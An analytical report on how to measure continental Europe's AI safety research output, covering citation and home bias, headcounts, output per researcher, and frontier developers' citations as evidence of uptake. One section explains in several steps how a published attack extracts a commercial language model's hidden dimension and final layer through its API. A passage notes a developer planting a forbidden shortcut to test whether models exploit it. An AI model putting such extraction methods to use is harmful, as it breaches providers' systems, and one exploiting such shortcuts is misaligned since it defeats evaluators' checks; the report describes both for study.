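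They also found that the gap grows with time. The most and least cited of the ten largest countries differed by about 3.5 citations per paper one or two years after publication, and by about 23 after 15 years. All of the Almanac's safety papers are from 2019 or later, so today's gaps could widen.

In *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?*, Nishioka, Färber and Saier (2022) compared how unequally citations were spread across institutions for 36,628 biology preprints and for the published versions of the same papers, which kept the research itself nearly constant. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every institution is cited equally and 1 if a single institution gets all the citations, was 0.23 for the preprints and 0.12 for the published versions. Readers seem to rely more on the authors' institution when a paper has not yet passed peer review. If AI researchers behave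 the same way, the effect could be large in safety research, where so much work appears as preprints, and it would favour well-known laboratories.

In the largest recent study, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 39 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022. They modelled how many citations to expect between any two cities, given how much each publishes, the distance between them, the age of the papers and the cited city's general tendency to attract citations. That last factor absorbs differences in quality and reputation. They attributed any remaining difference to the pair of countries. Most countries favoured their own research, and others leaned towards the United States. China and Japan fared worst among the six largest producers, which also include Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

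Wu and colleagues also followed 8,179 researchers who moved abroad and found that they then worked mostly with people in their new country, but the origin of their citations changed little. This is some evidence that the address on a paper does not strongly affect where its citations come from. The team reserves the word "bias" for an unjustified direct effect of country, and some of what it measured could instead come from national funding programmes or other ordinary causes. The data cover only journal articles, so they leave out the conferences where much AI research appears.

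A preference for home research helps large countries most, since they have the most researchers to do the citing. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, separated the preference from the effect of size. They used 3.75 million articles from 461 leading science journals and defined home bias as

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications

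American papers got 37.1% of their citations from the United States. About 21.2% would be expected from the country's size, so its home bias is 15.9 percentage points, compared with 42.3 points for China. When Qiu and colleagues scaled home citations down to the expected level, the United States stayed first in total citations, but China fell from second to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany.

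The same correction gives a rough limit on how much home bias could explain in safety research. Removing 15.9% of American citations would lower the American average from 48.1 to 40.5. Germany's average, now 67% of the American one, would then be 80% of it if German papers had no home bias. They surely have some, because every country in the study did, so the true figure would be lower. If safety researchers cite like other scientists, home bias explains some of Germany's deficit but leaves a large part unexplained.

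*Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), a study of chemistry research by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, found that Chinese articles got half as many American citations as articles from other countries, and still 28% fewer after controlling for quality. No comparable study seems to exist for European papers, and the Chinese figure is a poor guide to how American researchers treat German ones.

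### Citations as a measure of quality

The main argument for citation weights is that no funder can read 56,000 papers, and without some weight a country can climb the ranking by publishing a lot of weak work. Citations at least record what other researchers chose to mention. Qiu and colleagues accept this reasoning. They treat a country's share of world citations as a sign of research quality on which the world agrees, so they keep citations but correct for home bias.

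How well citation weighting works depends on whether the errors in citations are random or biased. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) considers a citation accurate if the citing paper drew on the cited one. It measures bias as the difference between the average number of citations that papers get and the average they would get if every citation decision were accurate. In its worked example, five papers should average 5.2 citations but actually average 4.6. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of papers, so citations are a better guide to countries than to individual researchers, but bias remains however many papers are counted. In another of the paper's examples, articles that a journal had labelled as very important went on to attract more citations than articles of similar quality.

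Critics also object to treating all citations alike. Rungta and colleagues point out that a paper may cite another for background, for a method or for a result, and that their own data don't distinguish between these. A paper can also be cited because others think it is wrong. Qiu and colleagues, who use citations themselves, say that some are strategic or ceremonial. They found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to link papers on the same topic.

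Wu and colleagues worry that biased citations can lead people to systematically undervalue research from non-Western countries. Nishioka and colleagues advise funders to be even more careful with citations to preprints than with citations to journal articles.

For continental Europe, the critics' objections apply more to the average than to the top-cited share. Google's papers and differences in publication date distort the average considerably but explain little of Germany's 3.7-point deficit in the top-cited share. That deficit is good evidence that German safety papers attract less attention than American ones, but much weaker evidence that they are worse, because nobody has yet controlled for topic or location. A more direct test of quality would be to have experts score a random sample of papers from both countries, with names and affiliations removed.

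## Dividing output by the number of researchers

Germany publishes 22% as many AI safety articles as the United States and, by Stanford HAI's count, has 22% as many AI researchers, so output per researcher is about the same in both countries. This comparison is much more favorable to continental Europe than the totals are, but most of the researchers counted don't work on safety. The only detailed headcount of safety researchers doesn't solve this problem, because it includes hardly anyone in continental Europe.

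### What a rate has to match

A rate per researcher removes a large country's size advantage, but only if the numerator and denominator cover the same group. If the numerator includes university papers, the denominator has to include the professors and doctoral students who wrote them, each counted by the share of their time they spend on safety. Employment rules make this harder, because doctoral researchers in Germany and Switzerland usually have employment contracts, while American universities mostly treat theirs as students. A count of staff would therefore include more researchers in a Munich group than in a Californian group of the same size.

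Nobody seems to have such data for safety research by country. Most of the rates that can be calculated therefore divide safety papers by AI researchers of every kind, which mixes two quantities:

safety papers ÷ AI researchers = (safety papers ÷ safety researchers) × (safety researchers ÷ AI researchers)

Suppose two countries have 1,000 AI researchers each. In one, 50 people work on safety and write one paper each. In the other, 25 people work on safety and write two each. Both countries produce 50 safety papers per 1,000 AI researchers, even though the first has twice as many people working on safety.

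### The headcount of safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 FTEs work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese listed the organisations in the field, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" of the number of FTEs at each. The technical figure is the one to compare with ETO's article count, since ETO usually excludes policy research.

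The number of papers per person depends almost entirely on which papers go on top.

| Papers | Number | Per FTE |
|---|---|---|
| ETO's Almanac, yearly average for 2019–2024 | About 9,300 | 15.5 |
| AI Safety Research Tracker, 2025 | 744 | 1.2 |
| AI Index, security and safety papers only, 2025 | 641 | 1.1 |
| Tracker papers with a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 150 | 0.25 |

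A rate of 15.5 would mean that everyone in the field, managers included, publishes more than one article a month. The years don't match either. McAleese estimated 300 technical FTEs for 2022, which is closer to the middle of the Almanac's period, and that figure would give a rate of 31.

This is because people McAleese didn't count wrote most of the articles. McAleese counts company safety teams, non-profits, the UK AI Security Institute and a few university groups, mostly American. Carnegie Mellon has 646 articles in ETO's Almanac, or about 108 a year, but its only group on McAleese's list is Vincent Conitzer's, with 8 FTEs. Tsinghua University and the Technical University of Munich have 928 articles between them, and neither is on the list.

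The tracker's rate of 1.2 papers per person is plausible mostly by luck, because its papers also come largely from people McAleese doesn't count. Keeping only the papers with a confirmed link to the specialist organisations or their funders makes the papers and the headcount more comparable, and lowers the rate to about one paper for every four people. This rate is still rough because the tracker and McAleese list different organisations. It is also a poor measure of how hard people work, since the evaluation group METR (31 FTEs) and the UK AI Security Institute (50) spend much of their time testing models, and Constellation (18) runs a research centre in Berkeley that hosts other groups.

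Commenters on the post thought many of its numbers were too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put the center's number at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. The same researcher argued that the post really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. Another commenter noticed that McAleese had only ever revised past years' figures upwards, and suggested that the current figure might be 50–100% too low. Even with 1,200 FTEs, there would be nearly eight Almanac articles per person.

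Headcounts can also be too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there guessed that only a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI.

### Sorting the headcount by country

McAleese's table doesn't list countries, but most of the organisations have an obvious main base, so a rough sorting is possible. It leaves out three groups that have closed.

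| Main base | Technical FTEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 360 | Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29) |
| United Kingdom | About 143 | AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19) |
| Continental Europe | 13 | GoodAI and ACS in Prague (5 each), Lakera in Zurich (3) |
| Canada and China | 20 | LawZero in Montreal (10), Yaodong Yang's group in Beijing (10) |
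| Several countries, or unclear | About 68 | Apart Research (30), Timaeus (8) |

These figures are useless for comparing productivity. Germany, France and Italy together have about 800 safety articles a year in the Almanac, or 61 for each of their 13 people, compared with 5.5 for the United States and 2.9 for the United Kingdom. Germany has no rate of its own because none of the listed organisations is clearly German, so its 431 articles a year would be divided by zero. Apart Research has Danish roots and could arguably count as European. But even if all 68 unplaced FTEs were in continental Europe, the continental rate would still be nearly 10, well above the American one.

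The table is better evidence of where specialist organisations are. The Anglophone hubs are far ahead, with continental Europe accounting for 2% of technical FTEs, or 13% if every unplaced FTE belongs there. McAleese may well have overlooked some European groups, since commenters pointed out missing organisations, especially Chinese ones. Continental Europe has a larger share of the non-technical list, at least 79 of 489 FTEs, but 50 of those 79 are at the European AI Office, which supervises AI companies rather than publishing research.

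*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a project that may produce a better headcount. The project, for the fellowship programme MATS, set out to find every organisation in the field in the spring of 2026 and estimate its staff and annual spending. The project's author expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. If the count again starts from organisations that describe themselves as working on safety, university departments will be the hardest to cover.

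### AI researchers as the denominator

Counts of AI researchers in general are less relevant but much more complete. Stanford HAI counts "AI authors and inventors" using data from the company Zeki, which identifies people outside China from visible work such as papers, datasets and models. Its report also gives their number per 100,000 inhabitants, which makes it easy to calculate each country's population.

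| | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Almanac safety articles a year per 1,000 of them | Almanac safety articles a year per million inhabitants | AI Index papers in 2025 per 1,000 authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| France | 18,820 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 or less |
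| Italy | 13,230 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

All three continental countries match or beat the American rate in the third column, and their combined rate is 11% above it. Part of that lead comes from full counting. If safety papers follow the pattern ResearchBoard found across all fields, fractional counting would lower Germany's rate to about 85% of the American rate and France's to about 89%, while Italy's would stay above it.

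Switzerland has the most AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, at 110.5, compared with 64.8 in the United States. The Almanac's table doesn't give its exact number of safety articles. Switzerland would need about 535 over the six years to match the American rate per researcher, and it could have up to 931.

France and Italy look worse when output is divided by population. They publish about half as many safety articles per inhabitant as the United States, and Germany, France and Italy combined publish 65% as many. The three countries have fewer AI researchers per inhabitant, so a respectable rate per researcher still produces a modest amount of research. The population figure is probably more useful to a government deciding whether its country does enough, because a rate per researcher can't show that a country has trained too few researchers or lost them to other countries.

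Output per researcher can hide the loss of researchers to other countries. A Carnegie Endowment study of NeurIPS 2025 authors found that 60% of those who took their first degree in Europe now work there, compared with 89% for the United States. If a German graduate moves to Berkeley, Germany's count loses both the researcher and their later papers, so its output per researcher may not change.

The AI Index column is less reliable than the Almanac columns because its counts are small and the American count is unstable. In this column, Germany's rate is 22% below that of the United States. With the 788 papers Stanford HAI reports for 2024, the American rate would be 3.6 instead of 1.8, and the United Kingdom's rate would also be below the American one.

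Zeki has also probably missed many South Korean researchers. Its data include only 5,960 people in South Korea, fewer than in Switzerland, although the Carnegie Endowment ranks South Korea's KAIST third in the world as a source of top AI researchers. Dividing South Korea's 57 responsible-AI papers by 5,960 gives 9.6 per 1,000, more than five times the American rate. Europe's figures look more plausible, but a company that finds people through their online output won't find the same proportion of researchers in every country.

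### How much the definition of a researcher matters

A third estimate, from *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) by the European think tank Interface, defines the workforce differently. It uses public professional profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs to divide about 1.6 million people into three groups: those who know about AI but work in other roles; software and data professionals; and "AI researchers and engineers", who develop, apply or study deep learning.

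Germany has over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers by this definition, more than 75,000 software and data professionals, and nearly 25,000 people in the broadest group. Its 431 safety articles a year come to 25 per 1,000 AI researchers and engineers, but fewer than 4 per 1,000 people in all three groups. With Zeki's count, the rate was 8.9 per 1,000. Germany's rate therefore varies by a factor of nearly seven depending on who is counted.

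Even a consistent definition may produce errors that differ between countries. Interface warns that countries with stronger data protection norms may have fewer public profiles. If Germany is one of them, its workforce looks too small and its output per researcher too high. The language model that sorted the profiles was also right on only 80% of a test set of 100. Interface argues that totals are more reliable than individual labels, which is true if the mistakes offset each other. But if the model tends to label software engineers as researchers, it will overcount researchers in countries with many software engineers.

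Interface, unlike ETO, has data for cities. San Francisco has 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, and Amsterdam has 2.46. Munich has just over 3,000 in total, and Berlin has 2,850. These data would be a good denominator for comparing the Bay Area with European cities, but nobody has published the number of safety papers from each city.

### First authors at a conference

Another option is to count first authors at a top conference. For NeurIPS 2025, figures credited to *The Economist* give 2,152 first authors in China, 1,810 in the United States, 230 in the United Kingdom and 210 in Germany. The Chinese and American figures equal 37% and 31% of the 5,823 papers that the Carnegie Endowment counted, which is close to Carnegie's shares for all authors, 41% and 34%.

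Counting papers by first author avoids the double counting that can occur when every affiliation is counted. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) has a chart that can count one person for both a university and a company, and it notes that a growing number of NeurIPS authors have two affiliations. The analyst behind a viral chart of another conference gave every institution on a paper full credit, then made a separate ranking by first author. *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported from this analysis that Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, had less than 10% of the papers.

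Dividing the AI Index's responsible-AI papers by these first authors seems to put both European countries well ahead of the United States.

| | Responsible-AI papers, 2025 | NeurIPS first authors, 2025 | Papers per first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 103 | 230 | 0.45 |
| China | 812 | 2,152 | 0.38 |
| Germany | 68 | 210 | 0.32 |
| United States | 394 | 1,810 | 0.22 |

The two columns count papers differently, however. A paper led from Stanford with a co-author in Munich adds one to Germany's paper count but nothing to its first-author count. Smaller countries have more papers led from abroad relative to the number they lead themselves.

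Suppose a small country leads 100 papers and joins another 100 as a partner, while a large one leads 1,000 and also joins 100. If 10% of each country's papers are about responsible AI, the small country has 20 and the large one has 110. Dividing by the number of papers each country leads gives 0.20 and 0.11. The small country appears nearly twice as productive, although both devote the same share of their papers to the subject. The gap between the United Kingdom and the United States is about this large.

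Fractional counting would shrink the real gaps but probably wouldn't close them. On ResearchBoard's figures, Germany's lead over the United States would drop from 49% to about 28%, and Britain's from 106% to about 71%. The doubtful American count matters more, because using the 2024 figure of 788 papers would raise the American rate to 0.44 papers per researcher, about the same as Britain's and well above Germany's.

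The best fix would be to take both numbers from the same papers. Someone could find the first author of every paper at the six conferences, then calculate the share of each country's first authors who work on responsible AI. This would show whether researchers in Europe choose the subject more often than researchers in the United States, though it wouldn't measure productivity.

### The dispute over productivity

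Bibliometricians disagree about whether rates this uncertain are better than none. In *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators* (2016), Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo argued that nobody can judge research performance without knowing its inputs. The mean normalised citation score (MNCS), a form of normalised citation impact, ignores how many people a country or university needed to write the papers.

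Two invented institutes with ten researchers each illustrate their objection. The first publishes ten papers, each with twice the world average number of citations, so its score is 2.0. The second publishes ten equally successful papers and ten more that get exactly the world average, which lowers its score to 1.5. The second institute ranks below the first even though it matched the first's output and published ten more papers with the same number of researchers.

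Ludo Waltman and colleagues replied in *The elephant in the room* (2016) that the weak point is the quality of the data on inputs. Staff numbers are hard to get and often not comparable between countries, and any errors in them carry over into the productivity figures. Abramo and D'Angelo have done such calculations for Italy because a government database lists the country's university academics by name and field. Few countries have anything similar, and no official register lists AI safety as a field.

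For safety research today, Waltman and colleagues have the stronger case, though Abramo and D'Angelo are surely right in principle, and the institutes show why a ranking by average citations can mislead. Changing the definition of a researcher changes Germany's rate by a factor of seven, while the Almanac's rates per AI author differ by less than 50% between any two countries. A table of safety papers per researcher would therefore mostly reflect differences in the workforce data.

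Research spending is a possible alternative, and it would suit a funder who wants to know where money buys the most research. However, differences in salaries would bias the comparison. Interface cites a median software salary of $131,450 in the United States and $12,000 in India. European researchers also generally earn less than those in the Bay Area, so papers per euro would favour continental Europe even if papers per person were equal. Spending on safety is hard to separate from other spending, particularly at universities, where a professor's salary also pays for teaching. Computing costs can far exceed salaries in some kinds of safety research and barely matter in others.

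### When papers take less work

AI tools also make papers per person a weaker measure, because they make papers quicker to produce. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its explanation, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

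Papers per author would have stayed the same only if the number of authors had also doubled in two years. The cap still allows 24 papers a year, and because it applies to the submitter, co-authors can take turns submitting.

Something similar could be happening to safety research at conferences. The tracker found 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025. McAleese estimates that the technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year, so papers per FTE rose from roughly 0.7 to 1.2. AI assistance may explain some of the rise, but so may the arrival of university researchers whom McAleese doesn't count, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

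The Almanac ends in 2024, so AI tools should distort its figures less. In more recent counts, the comparison between regions could shift if some researchers gain more from the tools than others. Help with English is more useful to a team in Milan than to one in Boston, which might raise continental Europe's output per person without any change in the research. Access to computing power could have the opposite effect. If AI agents run many of the experiments, a San Francisco company with a large computing budget may publish far more per employee than a university group in Zurich, and the number of employees will become an increasingly poor measure of how much work went into the papers.

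Top-cited papers are a better measure, because only a tenth of each year's papers can qualify, however many people write. Dividing ETO's top-cited articles for 2019–2024 by Zeki's count of authors and inventors gives 7.5 per 1,000 for the United States, 9.1 for the United Kingdom, 7.6 for Italy and 5.4 for Germany. Germany produces 27% fewer top-cited articles per researcher than the United States, although the two are level when all articles are counted.

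## Citations by frontier AI companies as evidence of uptake

Citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, but they don't show whether frontier developers have used it. One way to look for this uptake is to check whose papers the developers cite. This assumes that if OpenAI cites a paper from Zurich, someone at OpenAI read it and used the result.

Citations by frontier AI companies are weak evidence of uptake, because most involve little or no use of the cited work, and companies also use research that they don't cite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 13 references, none of them with a lead author in continental Europe. But eight of them have authors at OpenAI, and the list omits an academic test on which OpenAI based one of its alignment experiments. Documented product changes and tests that developers name in their system cards are better evidence,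 though nobody seems to have collected enough of it to compare regions.

### How often a citation means use

A company's citation of a paper shows uptake only if someone at the company read the paper, the result affected the company's work, and the company cited the paper for that reason. Outsiders can see the citation but not whether these conditions were met.

Authors know best how much a reference influenced their work. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents rated each reference from 1, if their paper would have been very similar without it, to 5, if it had motivated the whole project. They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2.

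According to the study's preprint, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), authors found 58% of their references before a project began or in its early stages. They found the other 42% during analysis, writing or peer review, too late to influence many of their main choices.

*Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) applies a stricter test, counting a citation as important only if the citing paper used or extended the earlier work. An expert sorted 465 citations between papers on language technology into four types, and the two that met this test made up 14.6% of the total. The other two, which the team called incidental, were mentions of the earlier paper as related work and comparisons of results with it. A second expert labelled part of the sample and agreed with the first 93.9% of the time on which citations were important.

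The two studies' results are closer than they appear from the 14.6% and 54% figures. The preprint also estimates how often a reference has a major influence, meaning that it shaped a core part of the research, such as the choice of method. The estimate is 6.2% for a paper with one citation, 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6% for a paper with 10,000. The 14.6% for language technology is within that range. As a rule of thumb, a company that cites seven papers may have made real use of one. Neither study covered companies or AI safety, so the true rate for companies citing AI safety research could be quite different.

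The other six citations might give background, name a baseline or disagree with the paper. Disagreement is probably the rarest of these. In one immunology journal, only about 2.4% of citations were negative.

Incidental citations distort a regional comparison only if they are more common for one region's papers. Citations to highly cited papers are more likely to be meaningful, so a citation to a German safety paper, which has fewer citations on average, could mean less than one to an American paper. But the difference is tiny at typical citation counts. Interpolating between the preprint's estimates gives a 10.5% chance that a citation reflects major influence for a paper with 48 citations, the American average, and 10.0% for one with 32, the German average.

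A bigger problem arises earlier, when researchers decide what to read. In an experiment within their survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some authors how many citations each reference had and hid the number from others. Authors who saw a low number rated the paper's quality lower. *Citation counts reinforce the influence of highly cited papers* (2022), a co-author's post on the LSE blog, adds that common search tools display these numbers, and that roughly nine papers lose from this for every one that gains. Researchers at a company may therefore skip a good paper from a little-known European group for reasons unrelated to its content.

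### Use without a citation

Missing citations are harder to study because there is nothing to count. The closest evidence comes from patents. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2013) compared the citations in companies' patents with survey responses about what the companies' research labs had learned from public research. The citations reflected knowledge that researchers had written down but appeared to miss knowledge that reached companies privately or through contracts.

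AI developers can use outside research without citing it. They can hire a paper's author, pay the author's group to test a model, talk to the group, or adopt a published method without mentioning it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* cites reporting that AI companies increasingly keep research findings internal, and unpublished findings have no public reference lists.

Published documents can also be vague about their sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers the risks of an older model under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The company says it drew on "public literature, case studies, expert surveys" and its own judgement to identify scenarios in which the model might help someone build weapons. Some of that literature may be European, but the description doesn't name any papers.

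Developers sometimes forget to credit contributors, even a group they know well. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it added a note that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco had contributed to one of the biological risk tests, so a count of credits made on the first day would have missed this contribution.

These omissions probably don't affect all regions equally. Private channels are likely to be strongest between people who live in the same city or know each other socially, which favours the Anglophone hubs. Groups in continental Europe may depend more on published papers, whose influence citations capture better. If so, citation counts miss more American and British uptake than continental uptake, and make continental Europe look better than it should. Hiring has the opposite effect, because a company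 that recruits a researcher from Munich or Lausanne also gets what that person learned there, often without citing it.

### A ratio for comparing regions

A raw count of European references isn't very informative, because continental Europe also writes fewer safety papers than the United States. A fairer measure divides one share by another:

citation ratio = continental Europe's share of the safety papers a developer cites ÷ continental Europe's share of all safety papers

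A ratio of 1 means that the developer cites European papers in proportion to their number, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it cites them half as often as that.

The table applies the ratio to an invented developer. The first row covers its research papers and uses a broad definition of safety and full counting. Each of the other rows changes one of these choices.

| | Safety papers cited | From continental Europe | Share of citations | Share of the field | Ratio |
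|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, broad definition, full counting | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 12% | 0.75 |
| System cards instead of research papers | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 12% | 0.42 |
| Narrow definition | 250 | 15 | 6.0% | 5% | 1.20 |
| Fractional counting | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Leaving out papers with authors at the developer | 240 | 30 | 12.5% | 12% | 1.04 |

The same company appears to neglect European research in one row and favour it in another. System cards give the lowest ratio, but it is based on two papers, and a third would raise it from 0.42 to 0.63. System cards are more relevant to uptake than research papers because they are closer to the product, but they contain far fewer references.

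The narrow definition raises the ratio because it removes a larger share of Europe's papers from the field than from the developer's references. That would happen if the developer had cited little European work on topics such as explaining loan decisions. Under a broad definition, such papers lower the ratio even though nobody would expect the company to need them.

Fractional counting lowers the ratio here because most of the European papers that the developer cites are joint papers with American groups, so the 36 papers count as only 20. Excluding papers with an author at the developer raises the ratio, because only six of the 160 such papers it cites also have an author in continental Europe.

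Researchers in general cite the average German safety article about two thirds as often as the average American one. A developer that did the same would match the wider field, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that companies overlook Europe. It is more informative to compare a developer's ratio with the same ratio for university papers on the same topics and from the same years.

The sample also has to be large enough. If Europe's share of the field is 12%, a developer must cite about 113 safety papers before a ratio of 0.5 is clearly different from 1 at the 95% level. That assumes every reference is chosen independently, but authors copy references from their own earlier papers, so the necessary number is higher.

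### When a developer cites its own staff

European research can be hard to separate from a company's own. One example is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which presents a way to extract part of a commercial language model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send it requests.

A language model chooses the next word or word fragment by scoring every candidate, of which there may be 100,000. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. The scores can therefore vary in at most that many independent ways, however many prompts an attacker sends. By collecting enough score lists and counting those ways, the attacker learns the hidden dimension. Further algebra recovers the model's final layer, up to a transformation that the attacker can't determine.

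Commercial APIs revealed only the top few scores. But some let customers raise the scores of chosen candidates, so the team could push different ones to the top and work out the full list. For under $20, the team extracted the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048.

The paper has 14 authors. Nine were at Google DeepMind, two at ETH Zurich, and one each at OpenAI, the University of Washington and McGill University in Montreal. Under full counting, Switzerland gets credit for one whole paper, so a citation from Google DeepMind would count as a citation to continental European research, even though nine of the authors were the company's own researchers. Fractional counting by author would credit Switzerland with a seventh of the paper, and a rule against self-citations would exclude the paper.

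The result also depends on which company cites the paper. OpenAI had one author on it and Anthropic had none, so citing it would be mostly a self-citation for Google DeepMind, a self-citation to a small degree for OpenAI, and an outside citation for Anthropic. These classifications could change whenever an author changes jobs.

Removing self-citations can discard evidence of real use. Valenzuela and colleagues included author overlap in their software because they expected people to often extend their own earlier work. Author overlap alone was a weak sign, however. When they set the software to find 90% of the important citations using only this feature, just 22% of the citations it picked were important, compared with under 20% for guessing. It is sensible to calculate the ratio with and without self-citations, and to report joint papers as a separate group.

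### How closed the developers are

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026) has some evidence that developers mostly keep to themselves, in which case joint papers like this one would matter little. The study, by doctoral students in social science, uses a hand-collected set of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It links two institutions if researchers from both worked on the same paper, and makes the link stronger if there were several authors on each side.

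Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers of any institutions. But they ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with links to other well-connected ones. The students call the companies "surprisingly insular", though they aren't cut off, since 95.6% of the institutions belong to a single connected network.

A small group of people who have worked in more than one place links many of the other authors. Fewer than 10% of authors list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person is on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, so they probably took considerable experience with them. The students didn't publish a breakdown by country, so it isn't clear how many came from continental Europe.

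The students considered adding citations but decided against it. They couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought citations were much more ambiguous than co-authorship, and they were mainly interested in who works together rather than who influences whom.

Readers of the post objected mainly to the sample. One thought 200 papers was too few, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The reader guessed that adding the papers listed on the websites of MATS and similar programmes would bring in 400–500, many of them outside the original 200. The reader also suspected that universities look central partly because fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this could distort the result.

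Another reader noted that the students had chosen papers from one community's canon. The students had started from landmark papers and checked their selection against reading lists from LessWrong, a centre at Berkeley, a Harvard course and a textbook. The reader compared their 200 papers with the roughly 5,000 that cite just one of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions and that selecting papers by keyword might also have distorted the picture, but they plan to compare their results with a larger, less selective set.

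The second objection is more serious for a comparison of regions. American institutions compiled most of these lists, so continental European papers may be missing even if companies read them. A larger sample from the same lists wouldn't fix that.

The tracker's conference papers make the companies look more open. Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 safety papers on which it appears. It ranks third among lead organisations, so OpenAI and Anthropic each led at most 42. Others must have led at least 32 of OpenAI's 74 papers and nine of Anthropic's 51.

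*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also found a lot of collaboration. Dividing credit among authors shrinks its sample by about two fifths, mostly because the papers had co-authors outside its eleven institutions.

Both pictures could be accurate if companies write their best-known papers largely in-house and join university groups on ordinary conference papers. The three companies together appear on at most 232 of the tracker's papers, or 10%, so the great majority of conference safety research can reach them only through reading, hiring or personal contact.

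### References in system cards

Nobody seems to have counted the references in system cards by country. The tracker's team has suggested analysing whether papers from specialist organisations cite independent ones. This would be a useful start, but it would cover conference papers rather than system cards.

The GPT-6 Astra card is easy to count by hand because OpenAI puts a numbered list at the end.

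| Authors | References | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | GPT-Red, an automated attacker; three web pages on health |
| OpenAI staff with outsiders | 2 | Papers on monitoring and controlling models' written reasoning |
| Outsiders only | 5 | GPQA, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam |

All five outside references are tests of knowledge or skill led by American groups. Two come from Berkeley, and one each from New York University, the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, and CAIS with the company Scale AI. Eric Wallace, the lead author on the GPT-Red paper, was also the OpenAI author on the model-stealing paper, which the card doesn't cite. He has therefore worked both with ETH Zurich's researchers and on OpenAI's defences.

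Some of the references are hard to place:

- Humanity's Last Exam has hundreds of contributors around the world, including people at universities in continental Europe, who each wrote a few questions. Full counting would make it a European paper, although CAIS and Scale AI ran the project.
- One paper on monitoring models' reasoning has authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. It could count as American, British, Canadian or a self-citation.
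- OpenAI cuts every long author list after six names, so a European co-author further down doesn't appear in the card.

Only four of the 13 references are clearly about safety: the GPT-Red paper and three on models' written reasoning. All four have authors at OpenAI, so excluding self-citations would leave no safety references and the ratio couldn't be calculated.

Finding no paper led from continental Europe is therefore almost meaningless. Continental Europe produces perhaps 12–18% of safety articles. If it had produced the same share of the work OpenAI might have cited, a random set of 13 references would contain no continental European paper 8–19% of the time. For the five outside references, the chance of finding none is 37–53%.

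The reference list is also a poor record of what OpenAI used. The company adapted ExploitGym, which it describes as an academic test of hacking skills. It took some of the hardest problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software to test whether its models would exploit it. This counts as extending the work, the highest category on Valenzuela and colleagues' scale, but ExploitGym isn't among the 13 references. The list does include two of OpenAI's own web pages, cited only to support a remark that chatbots can help patients and clinicians.

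Citations are harder to count in the other developers' documents. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows no reference list. One can instead count the tests named in the headings. Those in the chapters on cybersecurity, harmlessness and alignment name eight that involve outside benchmarks or software: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, MASK, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena.

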